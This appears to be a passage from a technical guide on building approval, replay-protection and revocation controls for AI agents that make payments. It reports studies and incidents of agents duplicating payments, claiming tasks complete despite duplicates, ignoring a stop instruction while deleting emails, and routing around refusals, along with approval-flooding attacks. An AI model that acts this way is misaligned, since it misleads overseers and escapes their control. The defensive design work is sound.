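1. The authorization service issues a single-use token, and the agent uses it to send the money.
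2. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost.
3. The agent requests the same transfer again.
4. The service sees that the first token is spent, so it issues a second one under the same confirmation.
5. The agent sends another USD 500.

An approval can take effect more often than the person allowed even when every token is single-use. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay, and it requires no attacker. In one case, a single confirmation moved USD 1,000 although nobody used a token twice.

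Researchers tested how often agents repeat high-risk actions, such as payments and credential changes, when the outcome is uncertain. They gave models from three families 282 such actions, paired each action with four kinds of uncertain outcome, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 10,152 runs. In 4,036 of them (39.8%), the agent proposed an equivalent call again.

| What the agent experienced | Runs with an equivalent second call |
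|---|---|
| The acknowledgement got lost | 58% |
| The request timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| The agent delegated the work or restarted | 24% |

The rates for the three model families ranged from 36% to 44%. An authorization service that remembered only token identifiers issued a new token for each of these requests, which was certain because the researchers built it to work that way. The 39.8% is more informative, but it describes runs in which something had already gone wrong, so it doesn't show how often agents pay twice in practice.

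It also counts requests rather than completed duplicates. In Li's simulation, six strong models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated only 0.5% of actions after a lost reply. The models could look up whether an action had happened, and their instructions asked for everything to happen exactly once. A model that can check and has been told to be careful may not need to ask again, but the firm shouldn't rely on that when a table in its database can enforce one run per approval.

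### Issued, prepared and committed

Xu and colleagues propose a system called CapLease that keeps one lasting record per approval, however many tokens represent it. The record contains the action, the clerk's confirmation, the number of uses allowed, the period of validity, and the session and program that may use it. The database refuses a second record for the same action and confirmation. For invoice 1182, the record would go through three states:

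1. Issued: the clerk approves and the record appears. If the agent requests the payment again, it gets the existing record and no additional use.
2. Prepared: the executing service claims the record with a single conditional update, like the command that marks `ap-7731` as consumed. It derives the idempotency key from the record's identifier, the number of the use and the tool, and saves all this before it contacts the bank.
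3. Committed: the bank returns a receipt with the same key, and the service marks the payment as complete.

"Prepared" means that the service may have sent the order, but the bank may not have paid yet. If the service crashes in this state, it finds the record on restart and resends the order with the same key. The clerk can revoke the approval only while it is in the issued state, so clicking Cancel one second after preparation is too late. The screen should then show "sent, waiting for the bank" instead of confirming a cancellation.

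If the agent delegates the payment to another agent, the delegation uses the one run allowed by the original approval record. Otherwise both agents could pay with the same approval.

In tests, CapLease and an alternative called Server Ledger used the same records and transitions. CapLease gives the executing program an authenticated document that lists the terms of the approval, while Server Ledger keeps the terms in a database and gives the program only a reference. Neither allowed a duplicate in any test, including those with eight programs competing for one approval, crashes, and replayed confirmations. The protection therefore comes from the lasting record, not the document's format, and a firm that runs its own payment service can use an ordinary database table. The document is useful when separate organizations need to see the terms. It added little delay, as the whole sequence averaged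 0.92 milliseconds.

The guarantee holds only if the record never returns to an earlier state, repeated clicks on the same approval request count as one confirmation, and the service recognizes two versions of the same payment as the same. On 324 pairs of calls with equal effects, rules written for each tool cut the share wrongly treated as different actions from 13.9% to 0.9%. None of another 324 pairs with different effects was treated as the same action.

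The record also doesn't prevent a duplicate payment if the service requests approval again. A second request for invoice 1182 would create a new confirmation and a new record, and a clerk who thinks the first payment failed may well approve it. The payment service should therefore search for earlier payments of the same invoice before requesting approval. If it finds one with an unknown outcome, it should show that payment instead of the usual confirmation screen.

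A refusal should include its reason. In another test by Xu and colleagues, agents under attack safely completed 9 of 100 tasks when they received no explanation for a blocked action. They completed 37 with structured feedback and 55 with guidance on how to replan. For a duplicate request, the most helpful reply is the result of the original payment.

### Why checking first isn't enough

A careful program would ask the bank whether the payment exists before it sends another. Li tested agents that tried this, with the following results for the six strong models:

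| What happened to the first request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| It took effect, but the service reported an error 500 | 8% |
| It was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

Checking works in the first case because the payment is already visible. When the request is still on its way, the agent finds no payment and sends another request, and then the first one arrives. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending the request still caused a duplicate. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent receives an ordinary success message and has no reason to check.

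Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem of late requests unless there is a known limit on how late they can be. If the first order is lost for good, a program that always gets the invoice paid must eventually send a second one. If the first order is instead delayed until just after the program would send the second, every check before then gives the same answer as if the first were lost. The program therefore sends the second order, and the supplier gets paid twice.

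If the bank guarantees that every order takes effect within, for example, two minutes of being sent or not at all, the service can wait two minutes and then check. In Li's test with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes produced exactly one effect in 99% of runs. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour did so in only 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes. When every service offered keys and software attached them automatically, the figure was 94% and the average run took 1.5 minutes.

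When every service accepted idempotency keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% with no other change, because agents attached a key in 98% of runs with a fault. Software that silently retried failed requests without keys cut the share of runs that did everything exactly once from 72% to 50%. Developers should therefore turn off automatic retries in the library that calls the bank unless each retry reuses the original key.

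These results come from a simulation in which Li planted the faults, so the percentages measure how well each remedy works after a fault, not how often faults occur. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. The firm has to look for duplicates in its bank statements, because the agent's summary will rarely mention them.

### After a crash: possibly twice or possibly never

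If the receiving service honors a key, the payment service can resend the order until it gets an answer. If it doesn't, no design on the firm's side can guarantee exactly one payment, because the firm's database and the bank can't commit in the same transaction. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted their system in 12,000 test schedules and saw no duplicates as long as the receiving service honored the key, but duplicates appeared with a service that didn't.

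The firm then has to choose which error it prefers:

- Possibly twice: the service sends the order again after a crash unless it has a record of success. The action happens at least once, but a crash between the bank's payment and the firm's record leads to a second one.
- Possibly never: the service records that it is about to send the order and never resends it automatically. The action happens at most once, but a crash between the record and the sending means that it doesn't happen at all.

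| Action | Without a key, prefer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Possibly never | A late payment may cost a fee, while a duplicate sends EUR 4,850.00 that the supplier has to return |
| Routine message, such as a reminder to a colleague | Possibly twice | A second copy is a minor nuisance |
| Message that people act on, such as an order or an announcement to customers | Possibly never | Recipients may treat the second copy as a new instruction |
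| Deletion of one identified object | Possibly twice | Deleting it again changes nothing |
| Deletion by description, such as "the oldest backup" | Possibly never | The second run deletes a different backup |

Accepting that an approved payment may never run is safe only if somebody follows up. For invoice 1182, the service should stop, mark the payment as uncertain and alert the clerk, much as EffectMatch halts the workflow after a crash. The clerk can look for the invoice number among the bank's recent orders. If it isn't there, the order may only be late, so before approving another, the clerk should ask the bank whether the first could still arrive.

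Messages are harder to look up, since a mail system may not show a sent message immediately. Li found that when agents checked before resending after a lost reply, they still caused duplicates in 13.4% of cases if the lookup lagged, compared with 0.8% if it was up to date. When agents had no lookup at all, they asked a human operator in 87% of runs with a fault that had taken effect, and duplicated 13% of those actions, compared with about 30% when some lookup existed. A lagging lookup can therefore give a false sense of safety, and a team that can't fix the lag may do better to send uncertain cases to a person.

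A deletion is safe to repeat only if its identifier can't later refer to something else. If the agent deletes `report.pdf` and a colleague saves a new file under that name before the retry, the retry deletes the colleague's work. The service can prevent this by deleting the file only if its version number matches the one in the request.

Some actions can be rewritten so that repeating them does no harm. In Li's billing service, refunding a charge twice has the same effect as refunding it once, because the request names the charge. "Set the subscription to ten seats" is safe to repeat, but "add two seats" isn't. Changing the tool in this way is often easier than building recovery for the original version.

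### Approvals that travel to another system or session

A signed approval can be copied, and a nonce blocks the copy only at services that share a record of used nonces. Suppose the firm runs a second payment service in another data center, with its own database, in case the first fails. An attacker who copies the approval for invoice 1182 can present it to both services. The signature is valid at both, and neither database lists `ap-7731` as used, so each service pays.

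Domain separation stops an approval given in a test system from working in the real one, but it doesn't stop two copies of the same service from both accepting the same approval. The copies share a name, so they must also share one record of used approvals. If a copy can't reach that record, it should refuse the payment, because otherwise any outstanding approval could run twice. Token permits also rely on a shared record, since the token's program keeps one list of nonces for everybody.

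A service that accepts signed approvals from outside can delete a nonce once the approval has expired, because the service will reject any later copy as expired. If its machines' clocks may differ, it should keep the nonce slightly longer. If an approval has no expiry, it has to keep the nonce forever.

Sessions need a different rule. Including the session in the digest, as Kodathala and colleagues do, stops an agent in a second conversation from using the approval. But a crash can end the session, and the restarted agent has a legitimate reason to finish the payment in a new session.

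CapLease handles this by leaving the session out of the action's identity. The session, the task and the executing program restrict who may use the approval, but changing them never allows an additional use. A restarted agent regains permission to make the payment only if the service updates the existing record for the new session or the clerk confirms again. If the session were part of the identity, the restart would look like a new action, and the agent could pay again under the old confirmation.

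Testers can extend their reuse tests by sending the same signed approval to two copies of the service at once. They can also kill the service between preparation and the bank's reply, then restart it. In either test, the mock ledger should never show more than one payment.

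## Setting how long an approval lasts

The record for `ap-7731` lets the payment service pay invoice 1182 only once, but it doesn't stop that one payment from happening next week. For that, the approval needs a validity window. Approving a payment involves two waits, and each needs its own clock:

- The request clock starts when the service asks the clerk, and limits how long the question stays open.
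- The approval clock starts when the clerk clicks, and limits how long the service may take to act.

The request clock for invoice 1182 runs from 10:00 to 10:40 while the clerk is in a meeting, and the approval clock then runs for a few seconds while the service rechecks its records and sends the order.

A request can stay open for days if the service checks the preconditions after the clerk answers, because the check catches whatever changed during the wait. The service should also reread the records when the clerk opens the request, so that the screen shows current facts and the clerk doesn't waste time on a payment that is already out of date.

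An approval can usually expire quickly because software needs only seconds to act on it. A longer approval lets whoever holds it choose when to use it. If an approval is valid until Friday, a compromised agent could wait until somebody in finance has paid the invoice by hand, and then pay it again. Tsipursky adds that a five-minute permission for one narrow action is easier to audit than one that stays with a user through the afternoon.

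### What a single clock costs

Suppose a firm uses one clock of W minutes, from the moment the screen appears to the moment the payment runs. If nobody answers in time, the service asks again. The model needs two inputs, and both are assumptions, not measurements:

- The payment's terms change at random, once every 24 hours on average.
- The clerk's answer times follow an exponential distribution with a median of 20 minutes, so half of all open requests get an answer in any 20 minutes.

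This gives:

```
terms change within the window  = 1 − e^(−W/1440)
nobody answers in the window    = 2^(−W/20)
expected prompts per action     = 1 / (1 − 2^(−W/20))
```

The last line is calculated from the one above it. If each request gets an answer with probability q, the service needs 1/q requests on average. With a five-minute window, q is 0.159, so the average is 6.3 requests.

| Window | Terms change by its end | Requests that expire unanswered | Prompts per action |
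|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.35% | 84% | 6.3 |
| 1 hour | 4.1% | 12.5% | 1.14 |
| 8 hours | 28% | Almost none | 1.00 |

The 28% applies only to a payment that runs in the last minute of the eight hours, and most answers arrive much sooner. If every payment runs as soon as the clerk approves it, the terms will have changed before 0.17% of payments with the five-minute window, 1.4% with the one-hour window and 2.0% with the eight-hour window. The risk is closer to the figures in the table if the agent can delay an approved payment.

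The short window doesn't make the clerk answer faster. The median wait is still 20 minutes, but it is now spread over several requests. Real people do worse than the model, because a clerk who misses one request in a meeting will miss the next one too. If five-minute requests start at 10:00 and the clerk leaves the meeting at 10:40, the clerk will find eight expired requests and a new one.

Setting separate time limits for the request and the approval avoids this trade-off. Suppose a request stays open for eight hours, an approval lasts five minutes, and the service rechecks the terms after the person answers. The terms change before the answer in 2.0% of cases, and the service then asks again, for an average of 1.02 prompts per action. Every payment runs on terms that were current at the recheck. Even if the approval then waits the full five minutes with no further check, the chance that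 the terms change in that time is only 0.35%.

### How long people take to answer

There is little evidence that approvers' response times follow an exponential distribution, though it is convenient. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) analyzed nine months of logs from Duo, which confirms logins by sending a notification to the user's phone. The logs covered about 2,560 people at the University of California, Irvine, most of them students. The median answer took 6.9 seconds, and the middle half took between 4.8 and 10.5 seconds. An exponential distribution with the same median would put the middle half between 2.9 and 13.8 seconds, so the real answers were more tightly grouped.

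These users had just typed a password and were expecting the notification. A clerk who gets an unannounced request from an agent probably either answers within a minute or finds it hours later. The firm should therefore use answer times from its own logs to set the request clock so that, for example, 99% of answers arrive in time. In the model, that means a clock of about 2 hours and 13 minutes.

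Even among the Duo users, incomplete prompts caused 4.35% of logins to fail. Expired requests will be routine in any approval step, so developers have to plan for them.

### How carefully people answer

Repeated prompts take time, and they become a weaker check if people stop reading them. Anthropic has published the largest figures, all from its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. Neither number by itself shows that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless.

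The second post describes an experiment that comes closer. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one ordinary prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, and about 5% refused after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment where nothing of their own was at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers on their own machines. People who click quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner, which could explain part of the drop. And Anthropic used the result to promote its alternative, auto mode, an automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. The decline is still large, and it fits the accounts in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), where software practitioners described growing less careful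 over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure.

Many users turn approval prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by a user's 750th session. Over the same period, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That works for code edits, which a developer can undo, but works badly for a payment, which is over before anyone interrupts.

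*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information to judge, such as `python3 setup.py`, which can run any code the script contains. Some reports had both problems. Because every report describes something that went wrong, they don't measure how often approving everything ends badly.

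Evidence on login notifications supports the same conclusion, though it measures what users want more than what they do. In *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022), more than 95% of participants expected services to notify them about logins, but over 90% didn't want a notification for every login. The study recommends that services send them only when they suspect malicious activity.

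### Fewer prompts, and better ones

Showing people fewer prompts doesn't guarantee that they answer the remaining ones better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant. It took 18 actions, and seven of them, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action, another reviewed only those a model had flagged, and the third wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

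| Group | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| Saw what the model flagged | 10.0 | 54% |
| Wrote standing rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The people with standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action. The reason is unclear from Yan's study. Perhaps writing rules made people feel protected. The sessions were too short to test fatigue, and Yan assigned some later recruits only to the standing-rules group, so assignment wasn't fully random.

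The type of question matters too. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they noticed a danger, but they evidently read it. The firm could therefore send the clerk one list of the day's payments instead of 30 separate requests, and bind the approval to each amount and account on the list.

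Software can also decide which actions need a prompt, but it prompts for some harmless actions and misses some harmful ones. Weng's prototype passed 10% of known abuses, yet it would have prompted for 95.9% of normal commands, including the 87% it marked as uninspectable and others it recognized as risky. Most of these prompts would have appeared only because the tool wasn't on the trusted list. The sample counts rare tools as heavily as common ones, so a developer who mostly runs everyday commands would see fewer prompts.

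Better rules can catch more abuses without shortening the trusted list. Of the 133 abuses that passed, 85 wrote to temporary folders, which the prototype didn't treat as dangerous. Recognizing writes to sensitive folders and reading more kinds of commands cut the silent passes from 15% to 10%.

Another option is to have a model review requests in place of a person. Auto mode does this, and its figures compare well with the testers', but in Anthropic's own data it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognized the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent, such as the user's earlier approval of a similar action, which it in effect extended to the new one. Anthropic advises against using auto mode to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

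### Flooding the approver

An attacker can create fatigue by sending requests until the approver accepts one. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on pending approvals in any of the seven runtimes where they could measure this. In five of them, a single model turn created 20 pending requests.

Their own gateway allows one pending request per session and three per user, merges identical retries, accepts six calls a minute from each session, and locks out an agent after three denials. Flooding worked every time against their simulated approver without these limits, and 45% to 60% of the time with them.

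The limits help so little because an attacker can often succeed before reaching them. If the approver wrongly accepts each bad request with probability 20% and the lockout comes after three denials, the attacker gets through with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With 20 tries, it would be 99%. If a clearer screen cut the error rate to 5%, three tries would succeed 14% of the time, so a better screen reduces the risk more than a stricter limit does. The researchers chose their approver's error rates, and real clerks might do better or worse.

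Each limit needs some care:

- Merging: an attacker can defeat a rule for identical requests by changing one character. When a new request names invoice 1182 with a different payload, the service should withdraw the old one and show the clerk what changed, without sending another notification. It must not attach an existing approval to the new payload.
- Capping: one compromised agent could fill all three of the clerk's places and block honest requests. A separate cap for each agent prevents this. Month-end payments should go out as one list, since a cap of three would stop the 60th genuine invoice.
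- Denials: if the clerk has refused a payload, an identical request should get the recorded refusal and no new prompt. Denials should count against the invoice as well as the tool, because agents often look for another route after a refusal.
- Lockout: the service should tell the clerk about it, or a locked-out agent could leave a supplier unpaid without anyone noticing.

### When time runs out

If nobody answers before the request clock runs out, the service should refuse the action. Continuing by default would keep work from stalling, but in the model, with a five-minute window, it would let 84% of requests through without an answer. An attacker could improve those odds by sending the request when the approver is likely to be asleep.

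Claude Code's auto mode stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. If it is running headless, with no user to ask, it ends the process.

Some actions can't wait, such as shutting down a server that is leaking customer data. The firm can name a second approver who gets the request if the first doesn't answer, or approve a harmless emergency step in advance, such as disconnecting the server without deleting anything.

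The service should tell the agent that a request expired, not that it was denied, and should limit how many times it automatically asks again. For most payments, it is enough to send one reminder and then add the request to the clerk's list of open items.

When the approval clock runs out, the payment service has to enforce it in the same command that marks the approval as used:

```
UPDATE approvals SET status = 'consumed'
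  WHERE id = 'ap-7731' AND status = 'approved'
  AND expires_at > clock_timestamp();
```

The example uses `clock_timestamp()` instead of `now()` because in PostgreSQL `now()` returns the time the transaction began. With `now()`, a transaction that waited ten minutes for a lock on the supplier's record would pass the check even if the approval had expired during the wait.

Once an approval expires, the service should not start a payment under it, but it should still be able to check the outcome of one it has already sent. If the order for invoice 1182 went out at 10:40:20 and no reply came, the service can still retry at 10:50 with the same idempotency key.

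### Actions scheduled for later

If the clerk approves invoice 1182 on Monday for payment on Friday, a five-minute approval would expire long before the payment. The approval needs a start time as well as an end time, such as Friday from 9:00 to 12:00, and the digest has to cover both so that the agent can't change them.

At the model's rate of one change a day, the terms would change during 98% of four-day waits, and almost every scheduled payment would need a second approval. The firm can avoid this by checking only the facts the payment depends on. If a supplier's bank details change once every two years, the chance of a change in four days is about 0.5%.

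The service should check on Thursday as well as just before it pays. If it finds a new bank account on Thursday, the clerk has a day to notice the request, call the supplier and approve again, instead of the three hours left after a 9:00 check on Friday.

The payment service should also hold the order until Friday. If it gives the bank a future-dated order on Monday, the bank will carry it out without checking the firm's records, so the service will have to cancel the order whenever something changes. Token swaps are stricter, since the exchange enforces the deadline and nobody can extend it after signing.

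Asking for approval on Friday morning instead would leave almost no gap, but the payment would be late if the clerk were away. Approving early and checking late works well for payments with a due date. Asking late is better when the price or purpose may change during the week.

### Revoking an approval

A clerk who approves an invoice at 10:40 may learn a minute later that it is fraudulent. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough. Yan recounts an incident in which a safety researcher had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

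Revocation therefore belongs in the executing service. The same kind of conditional update that consumes an approval can revoke it:

```
UPDATE approvals SET status = 'revoked'
  WHERE id = 'ap-7731' AND status = 'approved';
```

If the command changes no row, the service has already claimed the approval, and the screen should tell the clerk to contact the bank.

A colleague who uncovers the fraud while the clerk is at lunch should also be able to revoke the approval. Revoking needs less authority than approving because it only prevents an action. The service should also check, just before paying, that the clerk still has the right to approve. Otherwise, approvals from someone who left the firm on Wednesday would still work on Friday. Tsipursky advises security teams and business managers to agree on revocation procedures before deployment.

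A signed approval is harder to revoke once another company holds it. Unless that company checks with the firm before acting, the approval keeps working until it expires. If it expires after five minutes, the problem lasts at most five minutes.

For a large payment to a new account, the firm can add a delay that gives the clerk time to notice a mistake and cancel. For example, the payment might have to run between ten and fifteen minutes after the clerk approves it. The service checks the preconditions at the end of the delay, so the wait adds little risk of outdated terms.

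### Starting values by type of action

The times below are judgments, not study results, so a firm should adjust them to how quickly its approvers respond and how often its records change.

| Action | Request stays open | Approval stays valid | Check before running | On expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier payment | Until the day before it is due | 5 minutes | Supplier's record and invoice | Refuse, remind the clerk once |
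| Scheduled payment | Until the day before | A few hours on the chosen date | The same, also a day earlier | Refuse and alert the clerk |
| Purchase at a quoted price | As long as the quote | Seconds, within the quote | The seller checks the quote | Get a new quote and ask again |
| Software release | Several days | 15 minutes | Approved commit and current target branch | Refuse, keep the change for review |
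| Command in a coding session | Until the session ends | Seconds | Files that the command uses | Skip the command |
| Deletion of many records | One working day | 15 minutes, after a 10-minute delay | Number and versions of the records | Refuse |

Actions that are easy to undo, such as editing a draft, may not need approval. Removing the approval prompts for them leaves the clerk more attention for the payments.

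Developers can add two cases to the aging test. In the first, nobody answers the request, and the ledger should stay empty. In the second, the clerk revokes an approval just as the service tries to pay, and the result should be either one payment or a revoked approval, but not both.
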